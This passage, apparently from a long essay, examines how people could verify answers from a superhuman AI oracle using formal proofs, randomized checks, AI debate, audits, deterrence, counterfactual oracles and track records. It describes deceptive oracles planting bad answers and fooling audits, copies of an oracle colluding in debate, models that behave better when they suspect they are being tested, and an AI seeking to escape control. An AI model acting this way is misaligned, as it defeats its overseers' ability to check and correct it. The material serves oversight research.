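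Nesterov points out that people already use programs whose workings nobody can explain, such as neural networks that beat grandmasters at chess. A theorem can also be useful when nobody can explain its proof. Mathematicians have spent a century proving results that hold if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and they can now drop that condition without reading any of Alpöge's code.

Mathematicians cannot yet use the ideas inside the proof. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson argues that if they understood the new ideas in the October papers, they could use them in many new ways, some of practical value. He adds that people could instead leave the understanding and the applications to AI. But each application would then be another AI answer that people would have to check.

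New proofs keep arriving. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP are different three days after the Riemann proof. Researchers have long treated this problem as a warm-up for proving that P and NP are different. Mathematicians built on the single proof from May in less than three months, but nothing suggests that they can absorb hundreds at that rate. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects that extracting the ideas from the Riemann proof alone will take years.

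### Where the limit is now

The limit has almost disappeared when the oracle supplies a Lean proof of a formal statement that experts have already vetted. A computer can check the proof, so people need very little time to confirm that the theorem is true. The number of such theorems they can safely accept depends mainly on their computing power.

The limit has moved for other questions. The institute could accept five results a day if it read whole proofs at 160 hours each. If each result came with a Lean proof and its statement took an hour to check, it could accept 800 a day. But if each statement relied on 5,600 lines of new definitions and an expert could check 100 lines an hour, each would take 56 hours and the institute could accept only 14 a day. Results without a Lean proof, which made up more than half of OpenAI's output in late November, would still have to wait for a reader.

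The gains carry over to other fields only where people can state exactly what they want. Software comes closest, as the zlib proof shows, although programmers often find it hard to write down everything a program should do. In physics, a proof shows what follows from a set of equations, but experiments have to show whether the equations describe the world. OpenAI's result shows that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down under certain forces, but real water may not behave the same way.

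Pagel mentions a harder case from late November, when the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a candidate quantum theory of gravity after months of work with GPT-6 Astra. Lean could in principle confirm that the theory is mathematically consistent with its assumptions, but not that gravity works the way the theory describes.

The Riemann check was quick partly because people had started building Mathlib nine years earlier and had agreed on the formal statement before Alpöge had a proof. An institute in another field could also prepare by writing and vetting its requirements before consulting the oracle, which would also prevent the oracle from choosing convenient definitions. If 56 hours of vetting produced definitions that served 1,000 questions, that would be less than four minutes of vetting per question. This preparation would help much less with medical diagnoses, which nobody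 has fully defined.

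## Using partial checks and AI checkers

A diagnosis may never come with a formal proof, but a doctor can compare it with a blood test in a few minutes. This is a partial check, which takes little effort but catches only some wrong answers. Its usefulness depends mainly on m, the share of bad answers it misses. If 100 of an institute's 10,000 daily answers are bad and m is 0.1, about ten bad answers will get through each day.

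It is hard to know m for an oracle that may choose errors the check will miss. For a few kinds of problem, mathematicians have proved a limit on m that holds whatever the oracle does. For other problems, people have to estimate m from experiments on weaker systems.

### A test with a proven limit

A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns by the ordinary method takes n³ multiplications of numbers, because each of the n² entries in the result requires n of them. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a way to check someone else's result with much less computation than redoing the multiplication.

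Suppose the first matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the second has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 5). The correct product has the rows (4, 10) and (10, 20), but the oracle gives (4, 10) and (10, 21). The checker tosses a coin for each column, gets heads both times, and then does the following:

1. In each row of the second matrix, add the entries in the columns that came up heads. This gives 2 and 6.
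2. Multiply the first matrix by those two numbers. This gives 1×2 + 2×6 = 14 and 3×2 + 4×6 = 30.
3. In each row of the oracle's answer, add the entries in the columns that came up heads. This gives 14 and 31.
4. Compare the two results. Since 30 is not 31, the oracle's answer is wrong.

The test exposes this error whenever the second column's toss is heads, which is half the time. A correct product always passes, and Freivalds proved that the test catches a wrong product of any size at least half the time. The one-half bound comes from the toss for a column that contains an error. If the other tosses stay fixed, changing this one from tails to heads changes the gap between the two totals in at least one row, so the gap in that row cannot be zero both times.

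After 20 rounds with fresh tosses, m is at most 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the full calculation takes a trillion multiplications. Twenty rounds of the test take about two billion, or 0.2% as many.

The limit covers strategic errors as well as honest ones, provided the checker tosses the coins after the oracle has given its answer. The engineers who have time to check only 95 of the bridge's hundred joints can likewise pick them at random after they receive the design, so that the oracle cannot know which five they will skip. They will then miss a single bad joint one time in twenty instead of every time. They cannot get down to one in a million, because a bad joint shows up only when someone checks it, whereas an error in a matrix product makes at least half of the possible tests fail.

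### Proofs that people can question or sample

In an interactive proof, a weak checker asks unpredictable questions of a powerful system that may be lying. Suppose an oracle with a good camera says that two pens draw different lines, though the lines look the same to everyone at the institute. Someone secretly tosses a coin to choose a pen, draws a line and asks the oracle which pen it was. If the lines do not differ, the oracle can only guess, and it has about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. If it does answer correctly 20 times in a row, the staff can be confident that the lines differ, even though they cannot see the difference themselves.

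Computer scientists have proved that this approach lets a checker with a modest amount of time confirm any calculation that needs a modest amount of memory, even if the calculation itself would take far too long for the checker to run.

A probabilistically checkable proof uses a special format instead of a conversation. If an ordinary proof has a million steps and only one is false, a reader who samples ten steps will almost certainly miss it. The oracle therefore has to rewrite the proof in a code that spreads the effects of any false step through the whole text. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that a checker can then test the proof by reading only three bits chosen at random. Each test has a fixed chance of exposing a false proof, so repeating it can make m as small as needed.

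Both methods require a question that can be defined exactly in mathematics, for example by a program that decides whether a proposed solution is correct. "Would an experienced engineer approve this bridge?" has no such definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems about these proofs are false for calculations that consult a source whose workings the checker cannot inspect, so the theorems would not cover a calculation that used the engineer's judgement as one of its steps.

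### How AI debate works

Debate is a way to bring human judgement back in. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. One AI system defends an answer, another criticises it, and a person decides who wins. For the oracle's footbridge, a debate might go like this:

1. The defender says that the bridge is safe and gives its reasons, including that every joint can carry its load.
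2. The critic disputes one claim, that joint 37 can carry its load.
3. The defender splits that claim into smaller ones about the size of the load, the thickness of the plate and the grade of steel.
4. The critic disputes the grade of steel.
5. An engineer reads the supplier's certificate for the steel, and the system that was right about it wins.

The engineer reads one certificate instead of analysing a hundred joints. If the defender splits each disputed claim into ten and the engineer judges the claim still in dispute after six rounds, that one judgement settles an argument with a million parts. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how much a judge must read when the defender writes out every step of a calculation and the critic points to one. For about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step the critic means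 and three more to check it.

All of this depends on the critic choosing well. If joint 37 is bad but the critic attacks joint 36, the engineer will correctly rule for the defender and the city will build an unsafe bridge.

The 2018 debate proposal assumed that the honest system had practically unlimited computing power. In the 2023 version, doubly-efficient debate, an honest system can win with not much more computation than it would need to solve the problem, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements also stays fixed however long the task is, so a person might judge no more sentences to assess a thousand-page contract than a ten-page one.

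This guarantee requires systems that can write out their whole argument in enough detail that people could have checked all of it with enormous effort. A correct answer here means the one that careful human judgement would support at every step, so debate cannot correct a mistake that people would make themselves.

One of the two systems must also argue for the truth. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) calls this assumption particularly concerning and adds that the systems need equal abilities and the right incentives. Training gives each system a reason to expose the other, but if both are copies of a deceptive oracle, they might prefer to agree on a false answer.

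In the 2023 scheme, people judge debates only during training. Once the system is in use, they accept the defender's answer unless the critic objects. If the critic is another copy of the oracle, its silence is not an independent check, because relying on that silence requires trusting the oracle.

### Flaws that neither system can find

A debate can fail even when the critic is honest and knows that the answer is wrong. Suppose the defender claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two secret 1,000-digit primes. The critic can use a quick test to learn that the number has factors, but not what they are. The defender divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that no range contains an actual factor.

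At least one of those claims is false, but the critic cannot tell which without finding a factor, which is practically impossible, so it has to pick a range at random. The defender then divides that range into ten smaller ranges, and after a few rounds the critic is almost certainly disputing a true claim. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that such arguments have also emerged naturally in experiments.

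The proposed remedy, prover-estimator debate, does not require the critic to find the flaw. Instead, the critic estimates how likely each smaller claim is to be true. The defender then picks a claim and says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right. The debate moves to that claim, and the process repeats until a person judges the last one. The defender gains only by finding errors in the critic's estimates, apart from a starting reward for agreeing with the critic's overall estimate.

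For the ten ranges, the critic can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. The defender does not know where the factors are either, so it will probably pick a true claim and show only that the estimate was ten percentage points too low. If it hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. The defender therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw it cannot locate.

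An honest defender can win against any critic if its argument is stable and it knows whether its smaller claims are true. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its smaller claims have only a small effect on the conclusion. An honest critic can win on average against a dishonest defender with comparable computing effort, even if the argument is unstable. If the only arguments for a true answer are unstable, the method rejects the answer, which is safer than accepting a bad one.

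The guarantee is seriously limited because it holds only on average over a collection of questions. It allows mistakes on a few of them, which could include a high-stakes one. The proven bound on the critic's work also grows very fast with the number of claims at each stage. With ten claims, it includes a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion. The theory is also still changing. A version from July 2026 corrects an error in the original main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

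### Conclusions that survive a few errors

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the average guarantee with one that covers each individual question. Its critic can dispute a claim or object that the whole argument is too sensitive to errors in its parts.

Suppose everyone agrees to accept whatever most of 99 studies show about a drug, and the defender says that 66 of them support it. If most of the studies don't actually support the drug, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 claims are false. A critic that examines one of the 66 at random has about a 26% chance of finding a false one, and ten picks raise that to about 95%. But if the defender says that only 50 studies support the drug, a single false claim would overturn the majority, and the critic would have to examine all 50 to be sure of finding it. The critic can instead object to the argument itself,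 in which case the defender loses.

Searching gets harder when each claim rests on another layer of claims. If every layer resembles the case of the 66 studies, the critic is guaranteed only about a one in 1,000 chance of reaching a false claim in one pass through five layers. It may need several thousand passes, but that is still far fewer than the roughly 9.5 billion claims in the full argument. Li and colleagues proved that no method can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

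People may not need a second AI to check a conclusion that would still hold if some of the judgements behind it were wrong. Chen and colleagues designed proofs in which one untrusted system defends its own work and the checker samples the judgements behind it. Suppose an answer rests on 10,000 judgements and would change only if more than 5% of them were wrong. A false answer must then rest on more than 500 wrong judgements, so a checker who samples 60 has at least a 95% chance of finding one. The rest of the proof confirms that the answer follows from the judgements.

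Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, reduced the human judgement needed to check such proofs by restoring the AI to a saved state between questions, so that it cannot adapt its answers to earlier questions. In their experiment, a program that recognises handwritten digits stood in for human judgement. The checker consulted it about 76 times, while the largest calculation would have needed 67 million consultations. The method fails if the AI can keep notes that the reset does not erase.

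A bridge cannot tolerate errors in this way, because one bad joint may bring it down. Checking only a sample is weak protection for any plan that fails if a single step fails. The engineers need either a critic that can find the bad joint and will report it, or enough time to check every joint themselves.

### Experiments with AI and human judges

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 14 open models and GPT-4o solve problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The models then judged one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. One of the larger models, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one, so m, the share of wrong solutions it accepted, was 0.32 for the weak model and 0.83 for the strong one. Weak models tended to contradict themselves,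 while strong models reasoned consistently from an early mistake to a wrong answer.

A better model may therefore get just as many errors past the same checker. At those rates, 32 errors would pass if a weak model made 100 in 1,000 solutions, and 33 would pass if a strong model made only 40. These models are old by late 2026, but the pattern suggests that a value of m measured on today's AI may not hold for a superhuman oracle. A better checker did not solve the problem either, since GPT-4o was only slightly more useful than a much smaller checker on solutions from strong models.

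*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate how quickly oversight fails as the gap in ability grows. The researchers set AI models against each other in four games and rated them on the Elo scale from chess, on which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. They then estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points above it in general ability, allowing for intermediate systems that each oversee the next.

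| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the true side after reading both arguments | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify one hidden opponent in a group of six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that an AI has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest figure, but a judge choosing a side at random would also be right about half the time. More encouragingly, stronger judges did better in debate, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. In the code game, attackers gained much more from extra ability than overseers did. All four games are simplified, and the figures are extrapolated from models available in early 2025.

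Two trials from October 2026 used human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technical developments (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*). In the main experiment, each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements instead, accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

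The starting figures are low because the experimenters arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a false belief. The debate group also started lower than the other group, which gave it more room to improve. Even after the debate, people chose the false statement 42% of the time, which is far too often for approving high-stakes answers. Weighted voting among several judges reached 65% accuracy. Results with AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop may be due to chance.

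*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) asked 369 people to read an AI debate about a detective story and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical trick probably has a smaller effect. But training a system to win debates would also select for tricks that work.

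Training against a fallible judge can make this problem worse. Wen and colleagues (2024) showed that training AI on human approval can lead it to give convincing but false answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a critic can help. The researchers trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%.

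The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, so the judge must have rejected many correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though they note that this may be too short to explain a subtle flaw.

Giving human checkers an AI assistant does not always improve their checking. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. An institute should measure how well its experts and its AI checker perform, separately and together, before choosing which to use.

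### Checkers that share blind spots

If each of k checks misses a share m of bad answers, and their misses are independent, all k together miss only mᵏ. If m is 20%, three checks together miss 0.8% of bad answers and five miss 0.03%. Extra checks help much less if 5% of bad answers contain a flaw that every checker misses. Each check can still miss 20% overall, but adding more checks can't bring the combined miss rate below 5%.

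| Number of checks | Missed per 100,000 bad answers if misses are independent | Missed if 5% of bad answers fool every checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 7,368 |
| 3 | 800 | 5,374 |
| 5 | 32 | 5,009 |
| 10 | Fewer than 1 | 5,000 |

Further checks cannot reduce the number below 5,000. This calculation also assumes honest errors. If a deceptive oracle knows about the blind spot, it can make all its bad answers contain that kind of flaw, and ten checkers will miss every one.

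Human programmers tend to miss the same cases too. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification. Across a million tests, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

AI models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Besides the 71 models described earlier, Kim and colleagues compared 349 others on a second set of questions. When two of these models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. When one model graded others against its own answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

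Consulting several models may therefore add little. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 among three forecasting models. At that correlation, if the models' errors are equally large, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error (a standard measure of its spread) by only about 15%, compared with 67% for three independent forecasts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise warns that a larger group of correlated judges costs more but makes the same mistake.

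Adding a different kind of check usually helps more than adding another checker of the same kind. A second AI that reads the bridge design may overlook the same joint as the first, but a load test on the finished span does not depend on how anyone read the drawings. Planting flaws, as in the test of the rota checkers, can also reveal shared blind spots. Suppose five checkers each miss 20 of 100 planted flaws. If their errors were independent, all five would almost never miss the same flaw, so if they all miss the same four, they share a blind spot.

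Checkers should also record their verdicts before they discuss an answer. Carro and colleagues found that in panels of similar judges, minorities who were right abandoned their answer more often than minorities who were wrong corrected theirs. In more varied panels, the opposite was true.

### What false alarms cost

A check can also fail by flagging good answers. Suppose the institute's oracle gives 10,000 answers a day, of which 100 are bad, and an AI checker flags 90% of the bad answers and 5% of the good ones. It then flags 90 bad answers and 495 good ones, so only about 15% of its flags are correct. Fully checking all 585 would take 5,850 hours, but the experts have only 800 hours a day.

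A more accurate oracle would hardly reduce this workload. If only ten answers a day were bad, the checker would still flag about 500 good answers along with nine bad ones, so fewer than one in fifty flagged answers would actually be bad. To keep the number of flagged answers within the 80 full checks the experts can do, the checker could flag at most about 0.7% of the good answers.

Making the checker less sensitive would reduce false alarms but also let more bad answers through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) found that, on a small set of deliberately difficult cases, an automated guard could catch every dangerous action only by also stopping nearly every safe one.

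If the institute has more answers than it needs, it can throw away all 585 flagged ones without investigating them. It keeps 9,415 answers, ten of them bad, so the error rate falls from one in 100 to about one in 940. That may be good enough for low-stakes answers. But a hospital cannot just throw away a flagged diagnosis, because the patient still needs a diagnosis.

When people have to investigate warnings, they can save time by requiring evidence with each one. Investigating "Joint 37 is unsafe" may take ten hours, while "the certificate for joint 37 lists a weaker steel than the design requires" takes about five minutes to confirm or dismiss. At five minutes each, 585 warnings would take the experts 49 hours instead of 5,850. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly recommends checking only the claims that would change the decision if they were false. An engineer who finds that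 the certificate matches the design can dismiss that warning, but still does not know whether the other joints are sound.

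## Trusting unchecked answers on the strength of checked ones

People can use the answers they have checked to judge an oracle's unchecked ones, much as an engineer who finds fifty of a bridge's hundred joints sound will probably worry less about the other fifty. In an audit, they fully check a random sample of answers and use the results to judge the rest. With a track record, they use the results of past checks to judge answers that nobody has checked yet. If this reasoning is sound, 80 checks a day could justify using far more than 80 answers.

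The reasoning can fail because the sample is too small to show that bad answers are rare enough, or because the unchecked answers differ from the checked ones.

### The rule of three

Suppose a share p of an oracle's answers is bad. One random answer is good with probability 1 − p, so n random answers are all good with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the institute checks n answers and finds nothing wrong, it can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest value it cannot rule out satisfies this equation:

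(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean checks needed | Time at 80 checks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 4 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 38 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 375 days |
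| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 103 years |

A clean audit on a single day shows very little. After 80 checks without a failure, the failure rate p could still be 3.7%, which would mean about 370 bad answers among that day's 10,000. Even after 375 days of clean audits, the oracle might be giving one bad answer a day.

These are the best cases, because they assume that the experts find no failures. If they find one, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 590 days. The experts may also miss a share m of the bad answers they check, which raises the limit from 3/n to 3/(n(1 − m)). The quick check of staff rotas described earlier missed 12 of 20 deliberate flaws. With a check that weak, the institute would need 75,000 clean results to rule out the same rate, or more than two and a half years of work.

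The formula also assumes that failures are independent. If bad answers come from a flaw that spoils a whole day's output, the 80 checks on any one day amount to a single observation. After 375 days, the institute then has only 375 observations, which are enough to rule out only rates of bad days above about one in 125.

### What engineers learned from safety-critical software

Engineers met this problem when computers began to control aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. Such a system would fail about once every ten billion hours on average. Seeing one failure would take about 1.14 million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. A single failure would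 still give only a very rough estimate of the rate. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing could not establish reliability at this level.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that people use rarely and can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the required 14 million or so tests take 16 days. But they warn that someone must also determine whether each result is correct. An oracle that answers one important question a month is used rarely enough, but its answers take too long to check. At ten hours per check, the institute's 100 experts would need more than 470 years.

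Fixing faults as they appear brings smaller and smaller gains in reliability. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives test data from a command and control program. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures turn up early, and the rest can take extremely long to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

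Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how confident an observer should be after a program has run for some time without failing. If the observer starts with no opinion about the program, t hours without a failure give an even chance of another t hours without one. By the same reasoning, if the institute's experts check 30,000 answers and find no bad ones, there is an even chance that the next 30,000 contain none. The experts need 375 days to do those checks, and the oracle gives the next 30,000 answers in three days.

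An observer can start with a stronger opinion, but then most of the final confidence comes from that opinion. In one of their examples, people want a program that has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but they are prepared to test it for only a thousand. The test can convince them that the program is that reliable only if they more or less believed it beforehand. Similarly, someone who already has good reason to trust an oracle can find a short clean record reassuring, while a sceptic who sees the same record should remain sceptical.

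For a bridge, that initial confidence can come from a well-understood theory and from safety margins, since a structure that holds twice the expected load will almost certainly hold the expected one. Software usually has no such margin, because it can handle heavier loads and still fail on an unusual combination of inputs. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, although another part recognises that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

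Some complex products do have excellent reliability records. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes out of service per year, until a large outage in January 1990. But people learned how reliable the switches were by using a great many of them. This method is sensible when a failure interrupts some calls, but it doesn't help if the first failure could do intolerable harm.

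### One planted answer among thousands

All of these calculations assume that failures are accidental. Suppose instead that a hostile oracle gives 9,999 good answers in a day and plants one bad one. An audit of 80 random answers has a 0.8% chance of including the bad one. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the experts would have to check 9,500 answers.

Audits work much better against an oracle that cheats often. If it plants 100 bad answers in a day, the same 80 checks have about a 55% chance of finding at least one. If it plants one every day, the experts have about a 95% chance of catching at least one within a year. On average, though, they would catch the first one on day 125, after missing 124 others.

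The institute can improve its odds by auditing the answers that could do the most harm. If 500 of the day's answers are high-stakes and the experts use all 80 checks on those, the chance of catching a planted answer among them rises, but only to 16%.

A track record is even weaker evidence here, because an oracle can choose when to start giving bad answers. If it waits until day 400 to give its first one, its record on day 399 will be perfect. That record will be accurate, but it won't help predict the next day's answers.

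### Deterring an oracle with audits

An audit can be useful without catching anything if the risk of being caught discourages cheating. Suppose a tram ticket costs £5 and a passenger without one loses £95 if an inspector comes. If inspectors check one ride in twenty, a passenger who never pays saves £5 on each of nineteen rides and loses £95 on the twentieth, so gains nothing overall.

For an oracle, let G be what it gains from a bad answer that people miss, F what it loses if they catch it, and q the share of answers they audit. On average, cheating gains it (1 − q)G and costs it qF. It has no reason to cheat if the cost is at least as large as the gain, which is true when

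q ≥ G/(G + F)

The institute audits 0.8% of its oracle's answers, so the loss must be at least 124 times the gain. If the experts recognise only half of the bad answers they audit, the loss must be at least 249 times the gain.

The oracle gains more by cheating on some answers than on others, and it can wait for one where the gain is large. Suppose cheating on an ordinary answer gains it 1 unit and the penalty is 124 units, so that auditing 0.8% of answers is just enough to deter it. If cheating on some rare answer would gain it 1,000 units, the institute would have to audit 89% of such answers to deter it. An audit rate based on the average answer would be far too low for the answers where cheating gains the most.

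Deterrence fails completely if one success is worth any penalty. As G grows relative to F, the required share approaches 100%, and the institute is back to checking every answer. This could easily be true of an oracle that wants to escape its owners' control. The most they can do to punish it is retrain it, switch it off or delete it, and they could do none of these if it escaped. An oracle that expects its owners to replace it next month has even less to lose.

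Even a large enough penalty works only if the oracle cares about it and has a realistic idea of how often people check. No penalty prevents honest errors, because the oracle does not know that it is making them.

### The counterfactual oracle

Another approach is to make cheating worthless, so that no penalty is needed. This is the idea behind the counterfactual oracle of Armstrong and O'Rourke, which works like this:

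1. The institute asks a question whose outcome a machine can measure later, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. The oracle writes its answer.
3. A random draw decides whether people will see the answer. It might hide one answer in a hundred.
4. If people will see the answer, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads it.
5. If the answer stays hidden, an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to how accurate the answer was.

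The oracle can therefore earn a reward only when it has no readers to influence. If it cannot predict the draw, its best policy is to make every answer accurate. In the audit formula, G is zero, so even a very small q is enough. An institute that can measure 80 outcomes a day could hide 80 answers out of 10,000 and read the other 9,920.

The reward has to encourage accuracy. One suitable rule is −(F − o)², where F is now the measured outcome and o is the oracle's answer. Suppose a profit is equally likely to be £4 million or £8 million. An answer of 6 is wrong by 2 either way, so the penalty is 4. An answer of 4 is exactly right half the time and wrong by 4 the other half, so the average penalty is 8. The oracle does best by giving the true average of the possible outcomes.

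Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been without one, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the published prediction was 6. The network learned only from hidden predictions. Its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones, because it was forecasting what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.

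A forecaster rewarded for published predictions could have done better by saying 10.5, because publishing that prediction would have made it true. The design prevents this, but its forecasts describe a world in which nobody has read them. Such forecasts work well as warnings but are less useful when people need to know what will happen after they act.

The setup suits only some questions. If the institute asks whether a treatment works, the answer is useful only if somebody tests the treatment whenever the draw hides the answer, so those questions still need trials. People also must not put a hidden question to a second oracle, because the first might predict that they will and forecast a world in which they have read the second oracle's answer. A request for a bridge design hardly fits, since a machine would have to judge the design without any person seeing it.

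The design is safe only if the oracle's only goal is its reward and it cannot tamper with the automatic scoring. An oracle with another goal still gains from a manipulative answer, so G is no longer zero. The idea seems promising for forecasting if developers can build such a system. The hidden answers cannot show that developers have succeeded, because an oracle with other goals could also answer accurately.

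### Whether the next question is like the last ones

A record of checked answers supports trust only in answers to similar questions. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on the setting in which it is used, and that the same operating system can fail far more often at one site than at another. They know of no convincing measure of similarity. They ask, for example, whether an automatic landing system is similar enough to a system that carries out the pilot's commands for the record of one to count as evidence about the other.

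A small change to a question can affect whether an AI answers it correctly. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and close variants, the average for those five fell to 85.8%.

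These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary use, because the researchers started from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, and 73% of the remaining errors involved visual perception. But they show that one correct answer is imperfect evidence that the next will be correct, even when the question barely changes. All five models could solve every family at least some of the time, so lack of ability alone doesn't explain their failures.

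An institute should therefore keep a separate record for each type of question. Suppose it has 30,000 clean checks, 29,000 of staff rotas and 1,000 of drug doses. The upper limit on the failure rate for doses is 3 in 1,000, not 3 in 30,000. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for each of ten types of question, the institute would need 300,000 clean checks, which would take more than ten years.

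### Records of earlier versions

A record of checked answers is also specific to the system that produced them. Developers replace their models often, and it is unclear how much of the old record applies to each new model. If a new version arrives every 90 days, the institute has time for 7,200 checks on each. At best, it can rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 2,400 before it has to start again.

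Earlier versions can still provide some evidence about a new one. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a development method that has produced n successes in n attempts. If people know nothing else, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten trustworthy models in a row, the chance that the eleventh is trustworthy would be 11/12, or about 92%, which is encouraging but far too low for high-stakes answers. The formula may also overestimate this chance, since it assumes that the attempts are alike and that people know the earlier ones succeeded.

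Developers use this kind of argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think that its newer ones are unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic also relies on evidence about how it trained the newer models and on direct tests of them. One limitation the report lists is that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

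An informal experiment suggests that such changes can happen between closely related models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports a test of two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable on a task with an easy opportunity to cheat. Version 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs and version 5.2 in 34%. When the author added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark that measures behaviour, the rate for 5.1 fell only slightly, to 53%, but the rate for 5.2 fell to 7%.

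The author calls the work very tentative, and these figures come from a single artificial task. Still, anyone who had concluded from version 5.1 that mentioning a test makes little difference would have been wrong about its successor. The safest policy is to keep using the version whose answers have been checked, and to treat an update as a new system until it has passed its own checks. This means giving up some improvements, at least for a while.

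### Systems that recognise a test

The drop from 34% to 7% points to a more serious problem. If a system behaves better when it thinks people are testing it, its record on tests is weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

Models now very often suspect that they are being tested. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examines some models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

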